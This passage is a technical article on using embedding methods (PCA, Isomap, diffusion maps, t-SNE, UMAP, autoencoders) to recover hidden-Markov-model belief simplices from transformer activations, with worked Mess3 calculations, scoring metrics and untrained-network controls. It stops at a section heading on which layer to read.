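# Choosing an embedding method to recover belief simplices from transformer activations: PCA, Isomap, diffusion maps, t-SNE, UMAP and autoencoders

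## Belief states and where a transformer stores them

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or arbitrary symbols) and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. To do this it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers often study how such networks work by looking for structure in them. Small transformers trained on artificial data are unusually good test cases because the researcher defines the random process that generates the data, and can use probability theory to calculate what an ideal predictor would need to keep track of. That quantity appears in the activations as a geometric figure. For a process with three hidden states, the figure is a triangle, often with a fractal pattern inside it.

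The researchers who first found the triangle calculated the correct figure and then fitted the activations to it. Embedding methods such as principal component analysis, t-SNE and UMAP also reduce long lists of numbers to two or three coordinates, but they use only the activations. Some of them might reveal the triangle to someone who had never heard of it, while others might bend it or put neighbouring parts of it far apart. To tell which, we first need to know exactly what the triangle is and how good the evidence is that transformers contain it.

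### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random generator with a fixed set of hidden states. At each step it moves to another state, or stays where it is, and emits a token as it does so. An observer sees only the tokens. One matrix per token describes the whole machine: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability that a generator now in state $i$ goes to state $j$ and emits token $z$,

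$$T^{(z)}_{ij} = \Pr(\text{token } z,\ \text{next state } j \mid \text{current state } i).$$

The sum of these matrices over all tokens is the ordinary transition matrix $T$, whose rows each add up to one.

An observer who knows the matrices but cannot see the state can do no better than hold a probability for each state, given the tokens so far. This list of probabilities is the belief state, a row vector $\eta$. Before the first token it equals the generator's stationary distribution, the share of time that the generator spends in each state in the long run. When token $z$ arrives, the observer multiplies the belief by the matrix of that token and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

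$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is more than a bookkeeping device. It is the probability that the observer gave to token $z$ before seeing it, so one and the same multiplication yields both the prediction and the next belief. Nothing else about the past is of any use: two token sequences that lead to the same belief have the same future.

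The belief simplex is the set of all probability distributions over the hidden states. It is a line segment for two states, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner one state is certain, and at the centre all states are equally likely.

### Mess3, worked by hand

Most experiments in this area use a family of HMMs called Mess3, which goes back to Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*. It has three states and three tokens, and each state has a token of its own. Two numbers set its behaviour. The first, $\alpha$, is the probability that the generator emits the own token of the state it arrives in; each of the two other tokens has probability $\beta = (1-\alpha)/2$. The second, $x$, is the probability of moving to any particular one of the other two states, which leaves $y = 1-2x$ for staying put. A high $\alpha$ makes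 the tokens informative, and a low $x$ makes the states persistent. In the matrices that Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, write out, every entry is a product of two probabilities, that of the move and that of the token given the state of arrival:

$$T^{(z)}_{ij} = m_{ij}\, e_j(z),\qquad
m_{ij} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } i = j \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}\qquad
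e_j(z) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } z \text{ is the own token of state } j \\ \beta & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Token 0 belongs to the first state, token 1 to the second and token 2 to the third.

Take $x = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.6$, so that $\beta = 0.2$ and $y = 0.7$. The matrices for tokens 0 and 1 are then

$$T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & 0.03 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.14 & 0.03 \\ 0.09 & 0.03 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix},\qquad
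T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.14 & 0.09 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.42 & 0.03 \\ 0.03 & 0.09 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The stationary distribution is uniform, so the observer starts from $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. Suppose the first token is 0. Multiplying the starting belief by $T^{(0)}$ gives $(0.200, 0.067, 0.067)$, which sums to 1/3 because the three tokens are equally likely. Dividing by that sum gives the new belief, $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$.

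Suppose the second token is 1. Multiplying $(0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$ by $T^{(1)}$ gives $(0.096, 0.156, 0.052)$. These entries sum to 0.304, the probability of token 1, which is slightly less than a third because the observer leaned towards the first state. Dividing by the sum gives the new belief, $(0.316, 0.513, 0.171)$. The observer now favours the second state, but the first is still almost twice as probable as the third because of the earlier token. If the same two tokens had come in the opposite order, the first two probabilities would be swapped, so a belief depends on the order of the tokens as well as how often each has occurred.

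### Why the beliefs form a fractal

Each token maps every point of the triangle to a point in the same triangle. In Mess3 this map has two steps. The first accounts for the generator's move, which makes the observer less certain because the generator may have changed state. Every belief moves straight towards the centre and keeps only a fraction $1-3x$ of its distance from it, so in the example the triangle shrinks to 55 per cent of its side length. The second step uses the token as evidence. It multiplies the probability of the token's own state by $\alpha$ and the others by $\beta$, a ratio of three to one in the example, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This pushes the small triangle towards that state's corner. Token 0, for instance, sends the three corners of the full triangle to $(0.875, 0.063, 0.063)$, $(0.346, 0.538, 0.115)$ and $(0.346, 0.115, 0.538)$.

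After one token, every belief lies in one of three smaller triangles, whatever it was before. Each further token triples the number of triangles and shrinks them, so there are nine after two tokens and 59,049 after ten. In the limit, the remaining points form a set that repeats its pattern at every scale, though not exactly, because the rescaling step keeps straight lines straight but squeezes some parts of the triangle more than others. A collection of maps applied at random in this way is called an iterated function system. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, treat belief updating in HMMs as one in which the probability of each map depends on the current belief. HMMs normally produce fractal sets of beliefs, so Mess3 is unusual only in that its fractal is easy to draw.

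The fractal's appearance depends heavily on the two parameters. Jurgens and Crutchfield plotted this family across its full range. At $\alpha = 0.79$ and $x = 0.11$, the images of the three maps stay apart and the belief set has clear gaps, whereas at $\alpha = 0.01$ and $x = 0.01$ they overlap and the beliefs fill the triangle. The fractal disappears at two special values. When $x = 1/3$, the first step moves every belief to the exact centre, so only the latest token matters and three points remain. When $\alpha = 1/3$, the tokens carry no information and the belief never leaves the centre. For the example worked above, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated a fractal dimension of about 1.8, where a curve has dimension 1 and a filled triangle has dimension 2. They counted occupied boxes on grids of up to 300 divisions a side, using some 30,000 beliefs, so the second digit is not very reliable.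 The gaps matter more than the exact dimension when choosing an embedding method, because several methods begin by linking each point to its nearest neighbours.

### The belief simplex in the residual stream

At each token position, a transformer carries a single vector, called the residual stream, from its first layer to its last. Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both take the vector as input and add their output to it. After the last layer, a normalising step called LayerNorm rescales the vector, and a final matrix converts it into a score for every token. Any information about the past that the network uses to predict the next token must pass through this vector.

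Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment, reported in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained a four-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream and a context of ten tokens on sequences from Mess3. They set $\alpha = 0.85$ and $x = 0.05$, which gives clearer tokens and more persistent states than the worked example. The training data contained only tokens. After training, they ran all possible input sequences through the network, recorded the final residual stream, and calculated the true belief for each input.

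To compare the two they fitted a linear probe, that is, a regression which predicts the belief $b$ from the activation $a$ by an affine map:

$$b \approx W a + c.$$

An affine map is a linear map plus a shift. It can stretch, shear, rotate, flatten and move a figure, but it keeps straight lines straight and preserves ratios of distances along a line. This restriction matters because a map that could bend lines could produce almost any picture. The probe here has 195 adjustable parameters, far fewer than the tens of thousands of contexts. When Shai and colleagues plotted its predictions, the Mess3 fractal was recognisable in detail. The mean squared error was 0.0004 on activations taken before the final LayerNorm and 0.0003 on those taken after it. For comparison, the true belief after a single token in this process is $(0.85, 0.075, 0.075)$, and a guess at the centre of the triangle has a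 squared error of 0.40, or 0.13 per coordinate.

Because the activations have 64 dimensions, a probe might find a projection that resembles almost any chosen shape. Shai and colleagues tested for this with two controls, each repeated a thousand times. In the first, they fitted the probe on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent; the error stayed close to that of the full fit. In the second, they kept the fractal but shuffled which belief belonged to which input. The probe then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, as a regression does when its inputs carry no information about its target. The fractal also sharpened gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

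In Mess3, an affine probe cannot distinguish a network that stores beliefs from one that stores only the next-token probabilities it was trained to output, because those probabilities are themselves an affine function of the belief. In the worked example, the chance of seeing a state's own token next is 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in that state. The same paper includes a second process, in which different beliefs can share a next-token prediction and the network's representation of beliefs is spread over several layers. For that process, distances between the recovered points followed distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) far better than distances between predictions (0.31). Good prediction still does not guarantee an affine relation between activations and beliefs, so the nearly linear relation in trained networks is an empirical finding. The final scores behave like logarithms of probabilities,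 which are curved functions of the belief, and Shai and colleagues point to a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly.

Later work supports this result. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on the same process for ten times as many steps, and the probe's error fell steadily, roughly as a power law. But in one further network, trained ten times longer again, the error stopped falling somewhere past 30 million steps, then rose and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact belief and learns a close approximation instead. If so, the true belief simplex is a very good but slightly inexact template for what the network stores.

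In *Pretty Linear Liars* (November 2026), Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested whether the original trained network uses the directions that the probe reads. They shifted activations along those directions to represent a different belief and checked whether the output changed to match. With ordinary regression, as in the founding experiment, the output hardly changed. With ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, it followed the ideal closely once they chose the penalty's strength by its effect on the output. The error between the output and the ideal fell from 0.214 to 0.002.

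The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, ordinary regression sets

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance along the direction}},$$

so a direction in which the activations barely vary can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny covariance. In this network one direction, with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, held 91.5 per cent of the probe's squared weight. That figure sounds worse than it is. A direction's contribution to the predictions depends on its squared weight times its variance, and for this direction the product is next to nothing. The weights point somewhere useless for steering, while the predictions themselves come mostly from elsewhere.

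The ridge probe is a better guide than the ordinary probe to what an embedding method could recover without knowing the beliefs. It uses directions with plenty of variance and still predicts beliefs with an error of 0.004, at most about three per cent of their spread. But that error is about forty times the ordinary probe's on the same data, and the resulting triangle is visibly distorted. Because embedding methods are not designed to pick out directions with almost no variance, they will probably recover the distorted triangle, even where a probe can recover a near-perfect one.

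### Finding the triangle without the answer

Fitting a probe requires the true belief for every input it is fitted on, and calculating those beliefs requires knowing the HMM. The HMM is known in a test case, but for a language model trained on ordinary text nobody has the HMM's matrices, so there is no target to regress on. An embedding method has to work without that target. Even when it succeeds, it doesn't label the corners, for example, so the result can at best match the true triangle up to some transformation.

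Six methods are the obvious candidates. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most and uses the first few as coordinates. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance between points as the shortest path through the resulting graph, and arranges the points so that straight-line distances match those path lengths. Diffusion maps define a random walk between data points in which shorter steps are more likely, and use the patterns that fade most slowly as coordinates. t-SNE converts distances into probabilities that points are neighbours, then arranges the points on a plane so that the probabilities there match as closely as possible. UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and arranges the points so that linked ones attract and unlinked ones repel each other. An autoencoder is a neural network trained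 to reproduce each activation after compressing it to a few numbers, which serve as the coordinates.

No published study appears to have run all six methods on the activations of transformers trained on HMMs. Most of the direct evidence concerns PCA. Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers across a range of Mess3 settings, and plain PCA of the final activations gave pictures that closely resemble the true belief triangles. After attention but before the MLP, the same analysis showed a different fractal. Simplex, the research organisation where several of these researchers work, stresses in its summary that this analysis is unsupervised, because the true beliefs were used only to colour the points. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on five processes at once, three of them Mess3. They used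 PCA to count how many dimensions the activations occupy, which was about ten, as their theory predicted, but returned to regression to recover the shape of each process's beliefs.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) is the closest work that uses autoencoders. Its pipeline combines sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation by a few active units out of many, with clustering and a separate step that fits a simplex. Levinson validated the pipeline on a transformer trained on a composite HMM with known beliefs, then applied it to Gemma-2-9B, a language model. The paper tests only this pipeline and does not compare an ordinary autoencoder with the other five methods.

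Judgements about the six methods therefore have to rely on three kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in strength. Measurements on transformers trained on HMMs are direct evidence, but they come from small networks and a handful of processes. Measurements on other data, such as artificial surfaces of known shape, show how a method behaves when the right answer is known, but they carry over only as far as the activations resemble those data in noise, curvature and evenness of sampling. Finally, some behaviour follows from a method's objective, the quantity it minimises or maximises. For example, PCA is an affine map, so it cannot bend a flat triangle. Such conclusions need no experiment if their assumptions hold, but only measurement can show whether a given transformer stores its beliefs on a flat surface.

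## What can be recovered, and how to score it

Even a perfect embedding method cannot recover everything about the belief simplex, because some of its features are absent from the activations and others are finer than the network's precision. A fair score should not penalize a method for missing these features.

### Why the shape is known only up to an affine map

Suppose a network stores beliefs exactly as a linear probe assumes, so that each activation is an affine function of the belief, $a = Ab + c$. If $G$ is any invertible affine map of the triangle's plane, such as one that doubles the triangle's width, the same activations are also an affine function of the transformed beliefs $Gb$, with a different $A$ and possibly a different $c$. The activations alone give no reason to prefer either description. The angles and side lengths in an embedding therefore reflect how the network stores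 beliefs, and a long thin triangle is as good an answer as an equilateral one.

Besides straight lines and the ratios of lengths along them, affine maps preserve holes, the number of separate pieces, and ratios of areas. A method that gets all of these right has recovered everything that can be recovered.

The network's output probabilities can be read directly, and they help a little. In Mess3 they depend on the belief in the same affine way for all three states, so they trace a smaller, undistorted copy of the belief figure. But the scale of the copy depends on $\alpha$ and $x$. Without those values, we don't know how large the copy is relative to the simplex, so we can't locate the simplex's corners.

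### The corners may lie outside the data

Take the worked example of Mess3 again ($x = 0.15$, $\alpha = 0.6$), and write $b_1, b_2, b_3$ for the current belief. The generator's move turns each $b_i$ into

$$m_i = x + (1-3x)\,b_i = 0.15 + 0.55\,b_i .$$

If token 0 arrives, the observer multiplies $m_1$ by 0.6 and the other two by 0.2, then rescales. Dividing top and bottom by 0.2 gives

$$b_1' = \frac{3m_1}{1+2m_1},\qquad b_2' = \frac{m_2}{1+2m_1},\qquad b_3' = \frac{m_3}{1+2m_1}.$$

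Endless repetition of token 0 drives the belief to the point where $b_1' = b_1$. Substituting for $m_1$ turns that condition into

$$1.1\,b_1^2 - 0.35\,b_1 - 0.45 = 0, \qquad b_1 = \frac{0.35 + 1.45}{2.2} = \frac{9}{11}.$$

By symmetry, the other two coordinates are 1/11 each. The observer never becomes more than 9/11 certain, however long the run of zeros, because the generator might have just moved.

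No other sequence of tokens gets closer to an edge. If every coordinate is at least 1/11 at some moment, then $b_1$ is at most 9/11, so $m_1$ is at most 0.6, while $m_2$ is at least 0.2. The next $b_2$ is therefore at least $0.2/2.2 = 1/11$, and the same holds for $b_3$. The observer starts at $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, so the bound always holds. The beliefs with every coordinate at or above 1/11 form a triangle whose sides are $1 - 3/11 = 8/11$ as long as the simplex's. Long runs of a single token approach this triangle's three corners, so no smaller triangle contains all the beliefs.

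For other settings the largest reachable coordinate $p$ solves

$$(\alpha-\beta)(1-3x)\,p^2 + \bigl[\beta + (\alpha-\beta)x - \alpha(1-3x)\bigr]\,p - \alpha x = 0,$$

and the ratio of the sides is $1 - \tfrac{3}{2}(1-p)$. With $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, the values in the founding experiment, $p$ is 0.989 and the ratio is 0.98. There the outer triangle of the data is almost the simplex itself. In the worked example it clearly is not.

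One might hope that a cleverer method would find the missing corners by some other route. It cannot, and the reason goes deeper than a shortage of data. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many HMMs can generate the same process, and in this case one can write down a rival. Take the corners of the 8/11 triangle as the three hidden states of a new HMM. Its matrix for token 0 is

$$M^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.13 & 0.13 & 0.02 \\ 0.13 & 0.02 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix},$$

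and those for tokens 1 and 2 follow by symmetry. All entries are non-negative because each token maps the 8/11 triangle into itself. The new matrices are the old ones in different coordinates, so the two machines give every token sequence the same probability. They also have the same number of states, so a preference for the smaller machine does not settle the matter.

Both machines produce identical training data, but the 8/11 triangle is the full belief simplex of one and an inner part of the simplex of the other. Identifying the original corners requires an extra assumption, such as the Mess3 rule that a token depends only on the state of arrival. Corner-finding algorithms should therefore be expected to return the 8/11 triangle, and that result should be scored as fully correct.

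### The central hole and the limit of visible detail

The same algebra shows that the beliefs leave a hole in the middle of the simplex, which an embedding ought to show. When token 0 arrives, $b_1'$ is smallest if $b_1$ was at its minimum of 1/11. Then $m_1 = 0.2$ and $b_1' = 0.6/1.4 = 3/7$. After any token, the belief in that token's own state is therefore at least 3/7. No belief after the first token can have all three coordinates below 3/7, so an inverted triangle in the middle is empty. Its corners are $(3/7, 3/7, 1/7)$ and the two permutations of it, so its sides are $3/7 - 1/7 = 2/7$ of the simplex's. An affine map can distort the hole but cannot change its share of the outer triangle's area, which is $(11/28)^2$, or about 15 per cent, so the hole is a useful test when the true beliefs are unknown.

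The corners of the hole are also the points where the three main pieces of the fractal meet. A long run of 1s followed by a 0 leads towards $(3/7, 3/7, 1/7)$, and so does a long run of 0s followed by a 1. The pieces for tokens 0 and 1 share that one point and no other. This is a coincidence of the chosen parameters. Repeating the calculation for general $\alpha$ above 1/3 shows that the triangles around the three pieces

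- overlap if $x$ is below $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$;
- touch if it is equal, as here;
- stand apart if it is larger.

At $\alpha = 0.79$ and $x = 0.11$, the threshold is 0.093, which agrees with the clear gaps in Jurgens and Crutchfield's plot for those values. At $\alpha = 0.85$, the threshold is 0.069, so the pieces in the founding experiment overlap along the edges of the figure but leave a central hole with sides of about 0.19.

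The network's precision limits the smallest detail that can be recovered. The probe error in the original experiment, 0.0004, corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.02. Near a corner of the figure, each repetition of the same token shrinks the remaining differences between beliefs to about 9 per cent of their previous size (9.2 per cent towards the corner and 8.3 per cent across). After one token 0, the belief in the first state can be anywhere from 0.395 to 0.989, depending on what came before. After a second 0 the range is 0.877 to 0.989, and after a third it is 0.978 to 0.989. Two repeats therefore reduce the differences left by earlier tokens to below 0.02.

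This estimate is rough, because the average error is a poor guide to the error at the corners, and neighbouring points may share the same error and so keep their relative positions. It still gives a sense of what to expect from a picture. When the process itself generates the contexts, about 51 per cent of positions follow three identical tokens, so about half of the data sit in three tiny clusters, each narrower than the probe's typical error. In the worked example, each repeated token shrinks a difference to 34 per cent of its size in the direction of the corner and 25 per cent across that direction, so it takes five identical tokens rather than three to reach the same limit.

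### The affine score and what it hides

Since the target is a shape up to an affine map, the natural score fits the best affine map from the embedding's coordinates to the true beliefs and measures what is left over. If $\hat b_i$ is the fitted belief for context $i$ and $\bar b$ the mean belief, the affine score on held-out contexts is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert b_i - \hat b_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert b_i - \bar b \rVert^2}.$$

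The fit from a two-dimensional embedding to a triangle has only six free parameters, so it can do little to make a bad embedding score well. Bends and large tears lower the score, but stretching does not. The score is also the same whether one treats the original Mess3 or its rival as the truth.

The weakness of the affine score is that it averages squared distances, and in a fractal nearly all of the squared distance lies in the coarsest levels. Among contexts that share their last $k$ tokens, the average belief is the belief of an observer who saw only those $k$ tokens. An embedding that shrank each such group to a single point would therefore keep the variance of the $k$-token beliefs and lose the rest. In the worked example, this embedding would score about 0.77 with one token (three points), 0.95 with two tokens (nine points) and almost 0.99 with three tokens (27 points). An embedding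 could therefore lose everything below the third level of the fractal and still have a score that most readers would take for success.

In real networks too, a high affine score is compatible with the wrong fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the fractal between attention and the MLP follows a simple formula: each past token adds a fixed contribution towards its own corner, and the contribution shrinks by a factor of $1-3x$ with every step back. In the worked example, activations that followed this formula exactly would still have an affine score of about 0.97 against the true beliefs, because the formula accounts for 0.134 of a total variance of 0.138.

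The remedy is to calculate the error by fractal level. Let $\mu_k(i)$ be the average true belief of all contexts that share their last $k$ tokens with context $i$, and $\hat\mu_k(i)$ the average fitted belief of the same contexts. The detail at level $k$ is $\delta_k = \mu_k - \mu_{k-1}$, with $\mu_0$ the overall mean, and the error at that level is

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat\delta_k(i) - \delta_k(i) \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \delta_k(i) \rVert^2}.$$

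A value near 0 means that the embedding shows the detail correctly, and leaving the detail out would give a value of 1. Because the groups are nested, the total squared error is the sum of the errors at all levels, each weighted by its level's share of the variance. In the worked example, those shares are about 77, 17 and 4 per cent for the first three levels and little more than 1 per cent for everything finer. Listing $E_1$ to $E_5$ separately therefore shows errors at the fine levels that barely affect the affine score. The calculation requires the true beliefs and enough contexts in every group, and its results are not useful below the resolution limit.

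### Scores based on neighbours and distances

Trustworthiness and continuity are the usual scores for embeddings in general. Both compare each point's $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding with its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original space, and neither needs the true beliefs. For $n$ points, with $k$ less than half of $n$,

$$T(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in U_k(i)} \bigl(r(i,j) - k\bigr),$$

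$$C(k) = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V_k(i)} \bigl(\hat r(i,j) - k\bigr).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the embedding but not in the activations, and $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ in the activations. $V_k(i)$ is the set of points that are among the $k$ nearest to $i$ in the activations but not in the embedding, and $\hat r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ by distance from $i$ in the embedding. A fold that lays distant parts of the figure on top of each other lowers trustworthiness, while a tear that separates neighbouring points lowers continuity.

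Both scores use only the order of distances, so a smooth bend that keeps neighbours together barely lowers them. A tear may also have little effect if it runs through a narrow place. In the worked example, the three main pieces meet at single points, so a method could pull them far apart while changing the neighbours of very few contexts. The specks cause a different problem. Half of the data lies in these three tiny clusters, so a small $k$ mostly tests the order of points within a cluster, where the differences are below the network's precision. Finally, both scores compare the embedding with the activations, which may contain more than beliefs. If the network also stores the position in the sequence, a faithful embedding will separate contexts that have the same belief. In a test case, one can avoid this by taking the neighbours from the true beliefs instead.

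In work on belief geometry, distance correlation measures how well the pairwise distances between contexts in the recovered figure correlate with those in the true one. (Statisticians also use the name for a different quantity, which tests whether two variables depend on each other.) Shai and colleagues used the squared correlation to separate beliefs from next-token predictions, measuring distances after the linear probe had mapped the activations into the simplex. The order matters because distances are not affine-invariant. If an equilateral triangle is stretched to twice its width, one side becomes about 1.5 times as long as the other two, so the correlation drops even though the embedding is perfect. An affine fit removes this problem, and the score is then a reasonable check on overall layout. Like the affine score, it depends mainly on the long distances and is a poor measure of fine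 structure.

### Fractal dimension as a score

A dimension describes fine structure directly. To estimate the box-counting dimension, one covers the figure with boxes of side $\epsilon$, counts the occupied boxes, $N(\epsilon)$, and finds the slope of $\log N(\epsilon)$ against $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The information dimension replaces $\log N(\epsilon)$ with the entropy of the distribution of points across boxes, so crowded boxes count for more. The correlation dimension is the slope of $\log C(r)$ against $\log r$, where $C(r)$ is the fraction of pairs of points closer than $r$. It is the easiest of the three to estimate from a few thousand points and gives the most weight to dense regions.

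Affine maps leave all three unchanged, but so do smooth bends and clean tears. A correct dimension is therefore only weak evidence that an embedding is right, though a wrong one suggests a problem. The slope is also meaningful only over a limited range of scales. In the original experiment, that range runs from the resolution limit of about 0.02 to the size of the whole figure, a factor of about 50. Below the resolution limit, the slope describes the network's errors.

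Published dimensions for Mess3 should be treated with caution. Besides the 1.8 for the worked example, Marzen and Crutchfield give a box-counting dimension of about 1.9 for $x = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. The 1.8 looks too high, because each of the three main pieces lies in a triangle with 21 per cent of the area of the triangle around the whole. If pieces shrank at that rate on every level, the dimension would be $\log 3 / \log(1/\sqrt{0.21})$, or about 1.4.

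A formula that Jurgens and Crutchfield adapted from the theory of chaotic systems points the same way. It bounds the information dimension from above by comparing how fast new token sequences appear with how fast each token shrinks the figure. When the figure shrinks too fast to fill the triangle but slowly enough to be more than a dust of points, the bound is

$$d = 1 + \frac{h + \lambda_1}{|\lambda_2|}.$$

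Here $h$ is the average uncertainty about the next token, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average logarithms of the shrinkage factors in the directions that shrink slowest and fastest. In Mess3, a token that had probability $P$ multiplies the area of a small patch by $(1-3x)^2\alpha\beta^2/P^3$. Since $-\ln P$ is $h$ on average, $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = \ln\bigl((1-3x)^2\alpha\beta^2\bigr) + 3h$. For the worked example, $h$ is about 1.09 and the sum is −1.66. If the two rates were equal, the information dimension would be 1.31, and a plausible difference between them raises it to between 1.3 and 1.4. The information dimension can be lower than the box-counting dimension, so this estimate alone does not rule out 1.8, but together with the area calculation it makes a value near 1.4 or 1.5 more likely.

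Where the pieces overlap, the formula overestimates the dimension, because two different pasts can lead to the same belief and the formula counts both. In an extreme case given by Jurgens and Crutchfield, with $\alpha = 1/3$ and small $x$, the bound is 2 although the belief never leaves the centre. *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes* (2021) proposes a correction that subtracts from $h$ the rate at which pasts become indistinguishable. The corrected formula is a conjecture for figures with more than one dimension.

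The published numbers are therefore poor targets for an embedding. It is safer to run the same estimator on the embedding and on the true beliefs for the same contexts, with the same box sizes or radii, and compare the two slopes.

### Untrained networks and token histories

A high score does not show that the network learned anything, because recent tokens determine most of the belief and every transformer, trained or not, receives the tokens as input. Two results from 2026 appear to conflict on how serious this problem is.

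In *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) trained transformers on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different parameters. For each sequence, the generator picks one process at random and uses it for all 127 tokens. An observer therefore has to infer both which process is active and its current state. The combined HMM has six hidden states, so the beliefs fill part of a five-dimensional simplex. If $w$ is the probability of the first process, the beliefs about that process's states form an ordinary Mess3 triangle scaled by $w$. Across all values of $w$, these triangles stack into a cone. The second process's triangles are scaled by $1-w$ and form a second cone, so one triangle grows as the other shrinks.

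A linear probe on the trained four-layer network recovered both cones with a held-out $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The recovered geometry contains more information than the next-token prediction, since a distribution over three tokens has only two dimensions and the beliefs have five. The geometry emerged most clearly when the initial weights were small.

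Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer networks on three versions of an HMM with four hidden states and six tokens. The versions differed only in their token probabilities, which made the state easy, medium or hard to infer. Here too, linear probes predicted the beliefs well, with an $R^2$ of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777. But probes on an identical untrained network and a regression on the last four tokens did about as well. These comparisons use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree.

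| Setting | Trained network, $R^2$ | Trained network, KL | Untrained network, KL | Last four tokens, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Several differences between the two designs could explain the contrast, but the most important is probably what the probe has to predict. In the four-state HMM, a single token is direct evidence for particular states, and old evidence fades quickly. Even the slowest-fading trace of an earlier state loses about a third of its strength at every step. A sum of contributions from the last few tokens can therefore come close to the belief.

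In the mixture, a regression that adds up one contribution per token cannot identify the active process. Mess3 treats its three tokens alike, so renaming them leaves the probability $w$ unchanged. All three tokens would therefore have to contribute equally, and their sum would carry no information about $w$. The evidence about $w$ is how often tokens repeat, which depends on pairs of tokens, and it accumulates over the whole context. A linear probe can read little of this evidence from an untrained network.

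The amount of training differs just as much. Ray and colleagues used a network after 45,000 updates on 512 sequences each. Abdullah X had 1,200 training sequences in batches of 256, or five updates per pass, and stopped after at most 30 passes, so no network received more than about 150 updates. Training ended as soon as the loss was within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal. In the hard setting, a network could meet that target without tracking beliefs at all. Calculated from the published matrices, even perfect knowledge of the hidden state would improve predictions there by only about 0.019 nats over always guessing the average token frequencies. The failure to beat an untrained network in that setting therefore reflects the stopping rule more than any limitation of transformers.

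The easy and medium settings are more informative, and other tests on the same networks found an effect of training in the medium one. Abdullah X sorted the activations into four clusters without using the true beliefs, used labels to match the clusters to hidden states, and compared the transitions between clusters with those of the HMM. In the medium setting, the trained networks had an error of 0.221 against 0.271 for untrained ones, a difference that is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0086$ over five pairs). In the easy setting, the errors were 0.114 and 0.120, too close to show a difference. Clustering the last four tokens directly gave much larger errors, 1.032 in the easy setting and 0.964 in the medium one, although the same tokens had done well in the regression. A control that matches a network under one method can therefore fail under another. Since embedding methods resemble the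 clustering more than the regression, each method needs its own controls.

For a single Mess3 process, one can calculate how well a sum of contributions from past tokens should match the belief. In the worked example, the best sum over the last four tokens would have an affine score of about 0.98. In the founding experiment, where the tokens are clearer, even a sum over an unlimited history would reach only about 0.94, because the belief saturates near the corners and a sum does not. The probe in that experiment left less than 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, so a sum over tokens cannot account for its result. The experiment's shuffling control could not have ruled out such a sum, because shuffling breaks the link between beliefs and tokens as well as the link between beliefs and activations.

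An affine score of 0.98 would therefore be excellent in one Mess3 setting and unremarkable in another. An embedding method's score on a trained network should be reported with two others from the same contexts: its score on an untrained copy of the network, and its score on the recent tokens alone, encoded as one-hot vectors. For the two-process mixture, the token control should also include counts of repeated pairs over the whole context, because those counts are the evidence that distinguishes the processes.

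## Preparing activations and control data

An embedding method can fail, or seem to succeed, because of choices made before running it, such as which layer and training checkpoint to read, which contexts to include, how many times to count each one, and how to scale the activations.

### Which layer to read

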